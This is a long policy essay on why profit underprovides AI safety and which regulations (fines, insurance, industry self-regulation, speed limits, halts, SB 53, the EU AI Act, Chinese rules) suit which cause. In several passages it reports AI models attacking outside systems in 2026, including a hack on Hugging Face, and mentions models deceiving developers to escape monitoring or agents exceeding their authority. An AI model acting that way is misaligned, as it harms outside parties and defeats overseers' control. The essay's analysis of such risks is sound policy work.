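A customer pays to avoid its own losses, so the price of a model doesn't reflect the harm accidents do to everyone else. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, complains that Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 30% of its length to risks but discusses lost jobs, rogue agents and catastrophes only as possible costs to Anthropic. With Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that also records who was harmed. The prospectus omits cases such as people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and Kenyan workers who labeled traumatic material. They hadn't bought the systems that harmed them and couldn't have switched to a safer supplier.

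Competition between customers happens to offset some of this. The ten travel agencies each choose 20,000 safety examples, although their joint losses would justify only 10,000. If we ignore consumers' gains from lower prices, 20,000 is the right number when accidents cost outsiders three times as much as they cost the agencies together. If accidents cost outsiders fifteen times as much, the right number is 40,000, but the agencies still choose 20,000.

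Some harms are too large for the developer to pay for. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than the whole industry could compensate. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion. They would therefore lose money on average by spending $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion of expected harm.

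For a company worth $10 billion, the expected loss would be only $100 million. A poorer developer therefore has less reason to prevent a very large harm, as well as less money to do so. Because ability and willingness are linked in this way too, it is even harder to tell from a trailing developer's wealth why it does so little about safety.

Customers also can't reward precautions they can't see. Suppose they would pay $10 more for a careful developer's model, being careful costs $7 per sale, and half of all developers are careful. If customers can't tell which half, they will pay only $5 more for any model, so careful developers lose $2 per sale on their precautions. If some of them stop taking precautions, customers have even less reason to pay extra. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' secrecy about their testing and safety practices makes their claims very hard for outsiders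 to verify.

Buyers could rely on a developer's reputation instead of inspection if people agreed on which developers deserved a good one. People disagree about Anthropic, and a travel agency choosing a chatbot can't judge who is right. Shortly before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signed a statement against the company's safety branding. The statement, quoted in the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

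### Can a company put its mission before profit?

A developer might want to invest more in safety than its customers will pay for, but its investors may not let it. Frontier models require enormous sums, and investors and suppliers of computing power can take their business to a competitor. If they suspect that a company will hold back the models they have financed, it loses their support and falls behind. On this argument, only profit maximisers can stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 fits this argument well. After the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

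Anthropic has tried to protect itself through its legal form. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, including the election of the other directors.

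In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs legally from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

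So Anthropic's directors could delay a dangerous model, and outside shareholders could do little about it, but nothing in the company's structure ensures that the directors will. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when that benefit became costly. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks serves good governance rather than AI safety.

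Being a public benefit corporation does not guarantee that a developer will prioritize safety. OpenAI is one, and its executives reportedly put release dates ahead of better monitoring. Control by a founder protects safety only if the founder wants it to. Musk controls xAI, which got an F in the safety index.

The structure also doesn't help keep customers or pay suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers far more than it holds in cash, so it can't go without growth for long. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal interest in the share price. But the causes they support will still receive more if the price rises.

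The claim that only profit maximisers survive is still too strong, because Anthropic has enough money to spend far more on safety than its customers demand without frightening its investors. The claim is much more convincing as applied to slowing down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that improves itself, so it has a strong commercial reason not to slow down alone.

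### Which kinds of safety will profit supply?

Profit works best where the paying customer suffers from a failure and can see it coming.

| Safety work | Who suffers most without it | Can customers check it? | What profit will probably supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, and agents that stay within their instructions | The customer | Largely, by using the model | Most of it |
| Protecting customers' data | The customer and its clients | Seldom before a leak | A good deal, and more if auditors can vouch for it |
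| Blocking help with weapons and cyberattacks | Outsiders | Partly | Cheap filters that rarely refuse harmless requests |
| Protecting model weights | The developer, and outsiders if the thief misuses the model | No | Defences against competitors and ordinary criminals, but not against the most capable states |
| Containing models during training and tests | Outsiders | No | Enough to avoid an expensive scandal |
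| Delaying or abandoning a dangerous model | Outsiders | Only if the developer announces it | Little, unless the developer has a comfortable lead |

The first row will cover more as customers let agents handle money, data and computer systems, because an agent that deceives its user or exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. But customers will pay mainly to remove the failures they notice. A business that runs 10,000 tasks a year can't distinguish a model that does something disastrous once in a million tasks from one that does so once in ten million. Yet over a billion tasks, the first model causes about 1,000 disasters and the second about 100.

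## Which policies suit which cause of the gap?

A policy makes models safer only if it changes what limits a developer's safety level, and that limit differs among the three invented developers. A could reach a safety level of 8 but pays only for 3. B is willing to pay for 8 but can reach only 3. C can reach 8 but stops at 4 unless its rivals also reach 8.

Suppose a government tries three policies, one at a time:

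- It gives away know-how worth three points of ability, although nobody's know-how extends beyond 8.
- It sets a minimum of 6 for every developer, with fines so large that no company would choose to pay them.
- It sets a common rule of 8 and publishes what its inspectors find at each company, but charges only a token fine for falling short.

| Policy | A | B | C | Three developers like C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
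| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 each |
| Free know-how | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 each |
| Minimum of 6, large fines | 6 | 3, and a fine | 6 | At least 6 each |
| Common rule of 8, token fine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 each |

As before, of A and B, only B benefits from know-how and only A responds to fines. The minimum also raises C to 6. The common rule achieves nothing among A, B and C, because A ignores it, B can't comply, and C doesn't raise its own safety once it learns from the inspectors that its rivals are still at 3. In a market of three developers like C, the same rule doubles everyone's safety with almost no enforcement.

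A government that finds a company at level 3 may not know whether it is A or B. If both are equally likely, free know-how raises safety by 1.5 points on average. Imposing the minimum achieves the same average gain but may ruin a well-meaning company. Doing both gains three points in either case, provided the government hands over the know-how first and gives the company time to use it. The only waste is the know-how that A didn't need, so if help is cheap, the government can act before it knows the cause.

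Other instruments can cost more when the diagnosis is wrong.

| Instrument | Cause it suits | What happens if the cause is different |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research, tools and subsidies | Inability | An unwilling developer ignores the help or uses it to go faster |
| Fines, liability and compulsory insurance | Unwillingness | A developer that can't comply pays, or closes, without becoming safer |
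| Speed limits and fewer competitors | Pressure from rivals | Useful products arrive later, and a careless developer remains careless |
| Release conditions and halts | No known solution | The public loses models that existing safeguards could have made safe |

### Help for developers that lack the means

Safety research is expensive, but others can copy its results cheaply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that developers do too little of it because each pays the fixed costs itself while much of the benefit goes to others. A government or industry body can pay for the work once and give everyone the results, such as tests, filter designs, examples of attacks and accident reports. Some of this material is dangerous to publish. For example, a description of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. A closed group can share such material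 more safely, but B benefits only if the group lets B in.

Competition law makes companies wary of working together. If three rivals agree not to release a model until it passes a test, they are protecting the public but also agreeing to delay a product, as a cartel might. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Joint work on a filter should therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement about release dates. Gan supports treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

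In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability.

Giving developers money or computing power is riskier than giving them know-how, because they can use it to move faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race but may make its AI harder to keep safe.

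Cheaper computing can make identical developers either safer or more dangerous, depending on how strongly performance adds to the risk. For example, a developer might have an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and its safety and performance might each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Suppose it doubles its computing power and keeps the same split between the two. If each extra 1% of performance lowers the odds by 0.5%, the additional safety work more than makes up for this, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 83%. If each extra 1% lowers the odds by 2%, the chance falls to 74%.

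Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only when two conditions hold. The first is that the careful developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks. The second is that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the difference in beliefs is small, subsidising only the careful developer often reduces safety.

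The result can reverse if being careful means expecting a disaster to do more harm. In that case, under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, the government should help the less careful developer. A careless company that falls behind will neglect safety to catch up, but with a comfortable lead it can take some precautions. The careful company gives up less safety to compete.

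A very large subsidy to one developer works because no rival can keep up, so that developer no longer needs to hurry. A moderate subsidy may leave the race close and make it more dangerous. These findings come from computer searches over many parameter values, not proofs. Developers in the model want performance only to win, whereas a real company with no rivals might still hurry to sell a better product.

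The results are a good reason to give trailing developers filters, testers and other things that are useful only for safety, and to be cautious with discounts on chips. Developers other than the winner can probably cause a disaster too, since models from several companies attacked outside systems in 2026.

### Penalties for developers that won't pay

The expected fine for skipping a four-week test has to exceed the cost of the delay to deter a calculating developer. For Anthropic, that cost is about $516 million, based on the weekly estimate given earlier. The actual fine would have to exceed about $2.1 billion if inspectors catch one in four companies that skip the test, but only about $690 million if they catch three in four. A government can therefore make up for smaller fines with better inspections.

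A fine large enough to deter Anthropic would bankrupt a much smaller company. Suspending a model penalizes companies more in proportion to their size, because each company loses its own sales from that model.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Lawmakers then don't need to know which safeguard is best, since the developer has a reason to find out. This works for harms that courts can trace to a developer and that the developer can afford to pay for. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, considers a proposal to charge punitive damages for near misses, while the company can still pay. But the law would have to define a near miss, and that definition could quickly become outdated as models change.

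Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial interest in preventing harm. They can charge careless developers more, inspect them, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover them. But insurance also weakens the developer's own incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers and ordinary liability already give developers a reason to prevent smaller product faults, so insurance adds less there. Trout recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic risks and encouraging a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Under this proposal, a developer could not insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but that company did not fund the research.

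Insurers may be unable to offer enough cover for this to work. According to Thomas, the entire pool of private nuclear insurers provides policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on one commercial aircraft. Suppose an AI developer with that much cover has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm to society by $50 billion but the insurer's expected payments by only $2.5 million, so a discount on the premium would hardly reward the developer for adopting it.

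When insurance is compulsory, refusing cover is a much stronger threat than raising the price, because it keeps the developer out of the market. An insurer with only a few customers might not be willing to refuse one. Thomas writes that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to reduce their customers' risks, then succeeded mainly by insisting on familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could similarly make trailing developers adopt basic tests and filters. That would narrow the safety gap but do less about the shortfall, because the insurer wouldn't know how to solve problems that Anthropic can't solve.

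### Should developers write the rules themselves?

Companies usually know more about their models than a regulator does. American finance deals with a similar problem through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities brokers. Brokers have to join, the industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can overrule it.

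Thomas proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that he wanted the leading developers to fund it, and independent experts and people from the open-source community to sit on its board. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) says the body would test models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among the idea's supporters. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order has stalled.

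In Thomas's example of how the body would work, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk has to submit the results of further tests before release. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the company. The government agency could go to court if the body failed to act. Because every frontier developer would have to join, a careful company would not be at a disadvantage to other members.

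The members might, however, write rules that suit themselves. Suppose A, B and C vote on a minimum level of safety. A votes for 3 because it doesn't want to pay for more, and B votes for 3 because it can't do better. C would accept 8 but is outvoted. The rule then permits what A and B were already doing, even though nobody acted corruptly.

Independent board members could outvote the companies. Thomas originally planned to give each company a seat, but by July preferred elected industry representatives, outnumbered by two or three independents. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Each new independent would need majority support from both groups, so that neither could fill the board with its allies. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government agency could write one instead. The agency would also have to approve every rule, because a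 private body cannot make binding rules alone under American constitutional law.

Finance offers some support for these precautions and some reason for doubt. In the early 1990s, many Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats for the public. The Cato Institute doubts that private experts and government would maintain a clear division of roles in AI, given the history of self-regulation in the securities industry. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think such a body could reasonably address a real coordination problem, but that choosing the type of institution has never been the main difficulty.

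An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's thousands. The public and the government could watch its members more closely, but each would be much more powerful than a typical broker. Self-regulation therefore looks more promising if most members resemble C than if they resemble A. If most members don't want strict rules, the independents and the government have to insist on them, and the arrangement becomes more like ordinary regulation.

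### Relieving the pressure to race

If a developer neglects safety because it fears being overtaken, regulators may need to limit how fast all developers can advance. Gan compares such a limit with only requiring more safety research. The table shows how the probability of catastrophe with three developers varies with the share of computing power they must devote to safety.

| Share for safety research | Developers race | A common rule also sets their speed |
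|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring developers to use 25% of their computing power for safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points if they keep racing. They respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which cancels part of the benefit. Coordinating their speed lowers the risk by 69 points without any increase in safety research.

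That response leaves no computing power for customers, so no real company would go that far. The model allows it because Gan leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the race. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much developers would offset a safety requirement. The broader point is still plausible, since spending more on safety doesn't stop a company from trying to finish first.

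A speed limit can help without being extreme. Gan's ideal rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, but a common limit of 10% would lower the risk to 52%, slightly less than under the 25% safety requirement. A limit of 5% would lower the risk to 40%. Such limits would be difficult to enforce, because companies use the same chips to serve customers, improve models and test safety. A company could describe capability research as safety research, and inspectors would need to understand its experiments to object.

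Critics also warn that if one country slows its companies down, development will move elsewhere. Gan's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that if two of the three developers follow the ideal rule and the third, in another country, keeps racing at its old speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%. If the third developer instead speeds up as much as the model allows, the probability is about 45%. A competitor that ignores the rule therefore removes roughly half the benefit. This estimate assumes that the third developer is as advanced and as dangerous as the others, and it doesn't count what the slower country might lose if its rival wins.

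Rules on market access can reduce the advantage of moving abroad. Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that the industry body has not certified. For open-weight models, the government could keep a register of approved versions, tested at public expense, and businesses would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

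This deals well with the worry about losing customers but poorly with the worry about weapons. A terrorist won't sign the declaration and may need only one copy of a dangerous model. Domestic rules also can't prevent an accident during training in another country. Thomas thinks the lasting solution is for countries to test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

Reducing the number of competitors is another way to ease the pressure. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve outcomes in some environments. The Harris School of Public Policy's *New research finds competition can make race artificial general intelligence less* (2026) quotes Dziuda, one of the authors, as favouring fewer firms combined with support for those that remain. Consolidation would need to come first, because extra resources make firms safer only once there are few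 enough of them.

Which companies survive also matters. If C is the only company left, it has no careless rival to fear and can go to 8, but A would stay at 3 even as a monopolist. The survivors may simply be the fastest companies. With fewer competitors, the remaining firms could also charge higher prices and would have more political power.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may release too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In the second case, too few firms enter the market, and reducing their number further would be a mistake.

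A government could also enter the race with its own developer that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this would offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Rivals would take such a project seriously only if it were close enough to the frontier, and frontier research is so expensive that a small public laboratory would probably change little. The government would also have to remain cautious, which it might not do if it thought it was in a military race.

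### When nobody knows how to comply

A government can't get a solution just by requiring one. If it required a safety level of 10, A, B and C could comply only with weaker models, if at all. The requirement would therefore limit capability until someone made the missing discovery.

Release conditions require developers to show that a model is safe enough before they sell it, so they can't pick the most convenient estimate of an uncertain danger and go ahead. But the conditions also block harmless models whose developers can't prove they are safe enough.

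Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. Imagine 100 models, five of them dangerous, and suppose each release is worth 1 unit to society. A test stops four of the five dangerous models but also 19 of the 95 harmless ones. The table gives the total benefit to society for two levels of harm.

| Policy | Each dangerous release does 10 units of harm | Each does 100 units of harm |
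|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 50 | −400 |
| Release what passes the test | 67 | −23 |
| Halt all releases | 0 | 0 |

The test is the best policy for the smaller harm, and a halt would waste a lot of value. But with the larger harm, the damage from one missed model outweighs the benefits of all the others, so a halt is better than a test that stops 80% of dangerous models. If the test stopped 90%, testing would again be better, with an expected benefit of 26.5 units. Research on measuring danger can therefore shorten a halt or make it unnecessary.

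Preventing theft or accidents during training may require developers to stop training more capable models, which they will hesitate to do unless their rivals stop too. In January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models what would make a halt possible. Two firms each decide when to stop development permanently. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. Each firm weighs the increase in profits from further development against the added risk. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain,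 it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the time they reach that point. With a delay, each would prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both to continue forever, which makes a disaster certain in the model. If the delay is short, they do stop, and they overshoot by a distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

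A joint halt depends on trust as well as detection. When each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival will never stop, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can even make a joint halt harder, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped. A larger improvement fixes this, since a firm that stops can then quickly show its rival that it has. A government that might want a halt should therefore have inspectors in data centres, and a way to share their findings, in place before the halt begins.

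### How strict should a rule be?

A stricter rule reduces the shortfall more but excludes more companies. With its free know-how, B can reach 6. A minimum of 6 then leaves three developers at 6, while a minimum of 8 leaves A and C at 8 and drives B out. If B's models are much less capable than the others, the government could exempt it from the higher requirement. It should be more reluctant to do so if B can build equally dangerous models.

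Thomas argues that compliance costs would do little to protect large incumbents, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. This is reasonable for a new competitor to OpenAI, but not for a small developer, which would have to spend 30% of its revenue on the modest safety programme costed earlier. In Thomas's later plan, the rules apply to companies with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models pass. This spares small developers but may miss efficient ones. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Thomas accepts that the threshold measures the scale of training rather than capability, and wants the government to replace it with a capability test later.

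A weak rule can be worse than none if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The general developer first makes the model safe to some level, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

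In their simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two share the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each earns

0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. The general developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A lower minimum can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a requirement of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38.

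Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement has this effect for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share. Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Without regulation, each did too little because half the revenue from its work went to the other. A private promise wouldn't solve this, since the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking it.

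The model leaves out harm to outsiders and competition between general developers, so it can't show how strict a rule for frontier AI should be. But it is a good argument against regulating only the hospitals, banks and software companies that use an AI model, because a frontier developer might respond by leaving more of the safety work to customers who are less able to do it.

A government can give all companies time to match the best performer, instead of choosing a fixed minimum. Japan's Top Runner programme does this for energy efficiency, basing its targets on the most efficient products on the market. Regulators then don't have to guess what is possible, because at least one company has already done it.

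The best performer may still be far from safe. Among A, B and C, the best is C, at 4, so a standard set at its level would be lower than the fixed minimum of 6. An industry that matched Anthropic would also fall well short of an A grade in the AI Safety Index. But the standard can rise over time. C stays at 4 because it doesn't expect its rivals to follow. If the law forced them to copy its improvements within a year, C might go to 8 and accept a temporary disadvantage. A would have a reason not to improve, since any improvement it made would become a permanent obligation. If every developer resembled A, none would improve first and the standard wouldn't rise.

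A combination of policies would avoid some of these problems. The government could set a fixed minimum for the most dangerous capabilities, and require all developers to copy a better safeguard once a competitor had shown that it worked at low cost. Anthropic's later filters, which cost it very little, would probably qualify, but a safeguard that depends on hundreds of specialists would not, at least until smaller companies could get help.

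Supervision can also vary with a company's behaviour. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with advice and persuasion. If a firm doesn't cooperate, they move on to warnings, then fines, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. When the firm improves, they become more lenient again. Thomas's plan includes a mild version of this, with extra tests for borderline models and closer monitoring of repeat offenders.

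The approach is attractive when a regulator can't tell A from B. The regulator offers both companies know-how, and B rises to 6 while A stays at 3. That is evidence that A's problem wasn't a lack of know-how, so the regulator can fine it. Neither company has to explain its motives, and B never faces a penalty for something it couldn't do.

Meanwhile, A has kept selling a model at level 3. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is small or reversible, but a regulator can't recall model weights after a developer has published them. For the most dangerous capabilities, the regulator would have to start with binding conditions and relax them only for companies that had earned its trust. A company may also have built its good record when obeying was easy. One that has reliably run a cheap filter might still refuse to delay a model for six months when a rival is about to overtake it.

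## What do the laws and agreements in force do about the gap?

Most of the rules in force in late 2026 make developers write down how they manage risk and then follow what they wrote. Few specify how safe a model has to be, and none limits the pace of capability research. The table lists the main rules.

| Rule or agreement | Developers it reaches | Who checks | Heaviest sanction | What it acts on |
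|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers, mainly the American ones | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Willingness to keep published promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The same |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, or removal from the market | Willingness, with equal duties for rivals in Europe |
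| Chinese rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Services open to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service | Willingness to control what models say |
| US testing agreements and August framework | Developers that take part | Several federal agencies | None in the agreements themselves | Knowledge of what a model can do |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | Auditors inside and outside each company | None | Conditional willingness |

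### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have to comply, but Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai probably don't.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that these assessments concern catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, so the law covers some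 dangers that arise before release. The law also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The state doesn't decide what a company has to promise in its framework. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kilpatrick (2025), another law firm, lists compulsory outside audits and a "kill switch" among the 2024 proposals that SB 53 left out. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore didn't stop Anthropic from giving up its pause commitment in February, a month after it took effect.

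The maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. On the estimate used earlier, skipping a four-week test would save the company roughly $516 million. The fine therefore could not deter a purely calculating developer even if inspectors caught every breach, though bad publicity might.

The first serious accusation under SB 53 is that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework. In that framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the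 Midas Project that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. If a court found one violation for each release, the fines could total at most $3 million. Writing three sets of risk tiers would have taken OpenAI very little time or money, so if the accusation is correct, carelessness might explain the omission better than a lack of means or pressure from rivals.

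The attack on Hugging Face also fell below SB 53's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack harmed computers, not people. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

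OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A conditionally willing developer would do this because a stricter law would also bind its American competitors, but so would a company that expected tighter rules anyway and wanted to help write them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will change little for these companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and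 publish annual reports. The legislature's original version would also have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, the part most likely to force an unwilling company to hold back a model.

Neither state does much for developers that lack the means to invest in safety. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support safety research, but California still has to fund it.

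### Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. For models with "systemic risk", they must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

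A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, and in most cases brings in independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies. Signatories still decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to justify that level to a regulator, which SB 53 doesn't require.

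The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, and it bases the fines on the previous year's revenue. If Anthropic's sales in the fourth quarter of 2026 only match the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. A fine of that size would be enough to deter the company from skipping a four-week test if the Commission caught at least about one in three such breaches.

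For a developer with sales of $500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, just over a tenth of the yearly cost of the modest safety programme described earlier. A small company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine each year than build the programme. It would have more to fear from the Commission's power to order a model off the European market.

The Act comes closer to binding rivals equally than the American laws do, because it covers American, Chinese and European companies that compete in the same market. But a developer can release a model elsewhere first, and the Commission would have trouble withdrawing model weights that people have already downloaded. The threshold also leaves out some efficient models, such as DeepSeek's V3.

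### China

China regulates AI services more than models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai run such services. The Cyberspace Administration can order a company to correct a fault or suspend the service.

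Unlike the American and European laws, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. Under the technical standard that accompanies the rules, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

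The tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. They don't establish whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they provide little protection against accidents during training or misuse of weights downloaded abroad. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control but is not binding.

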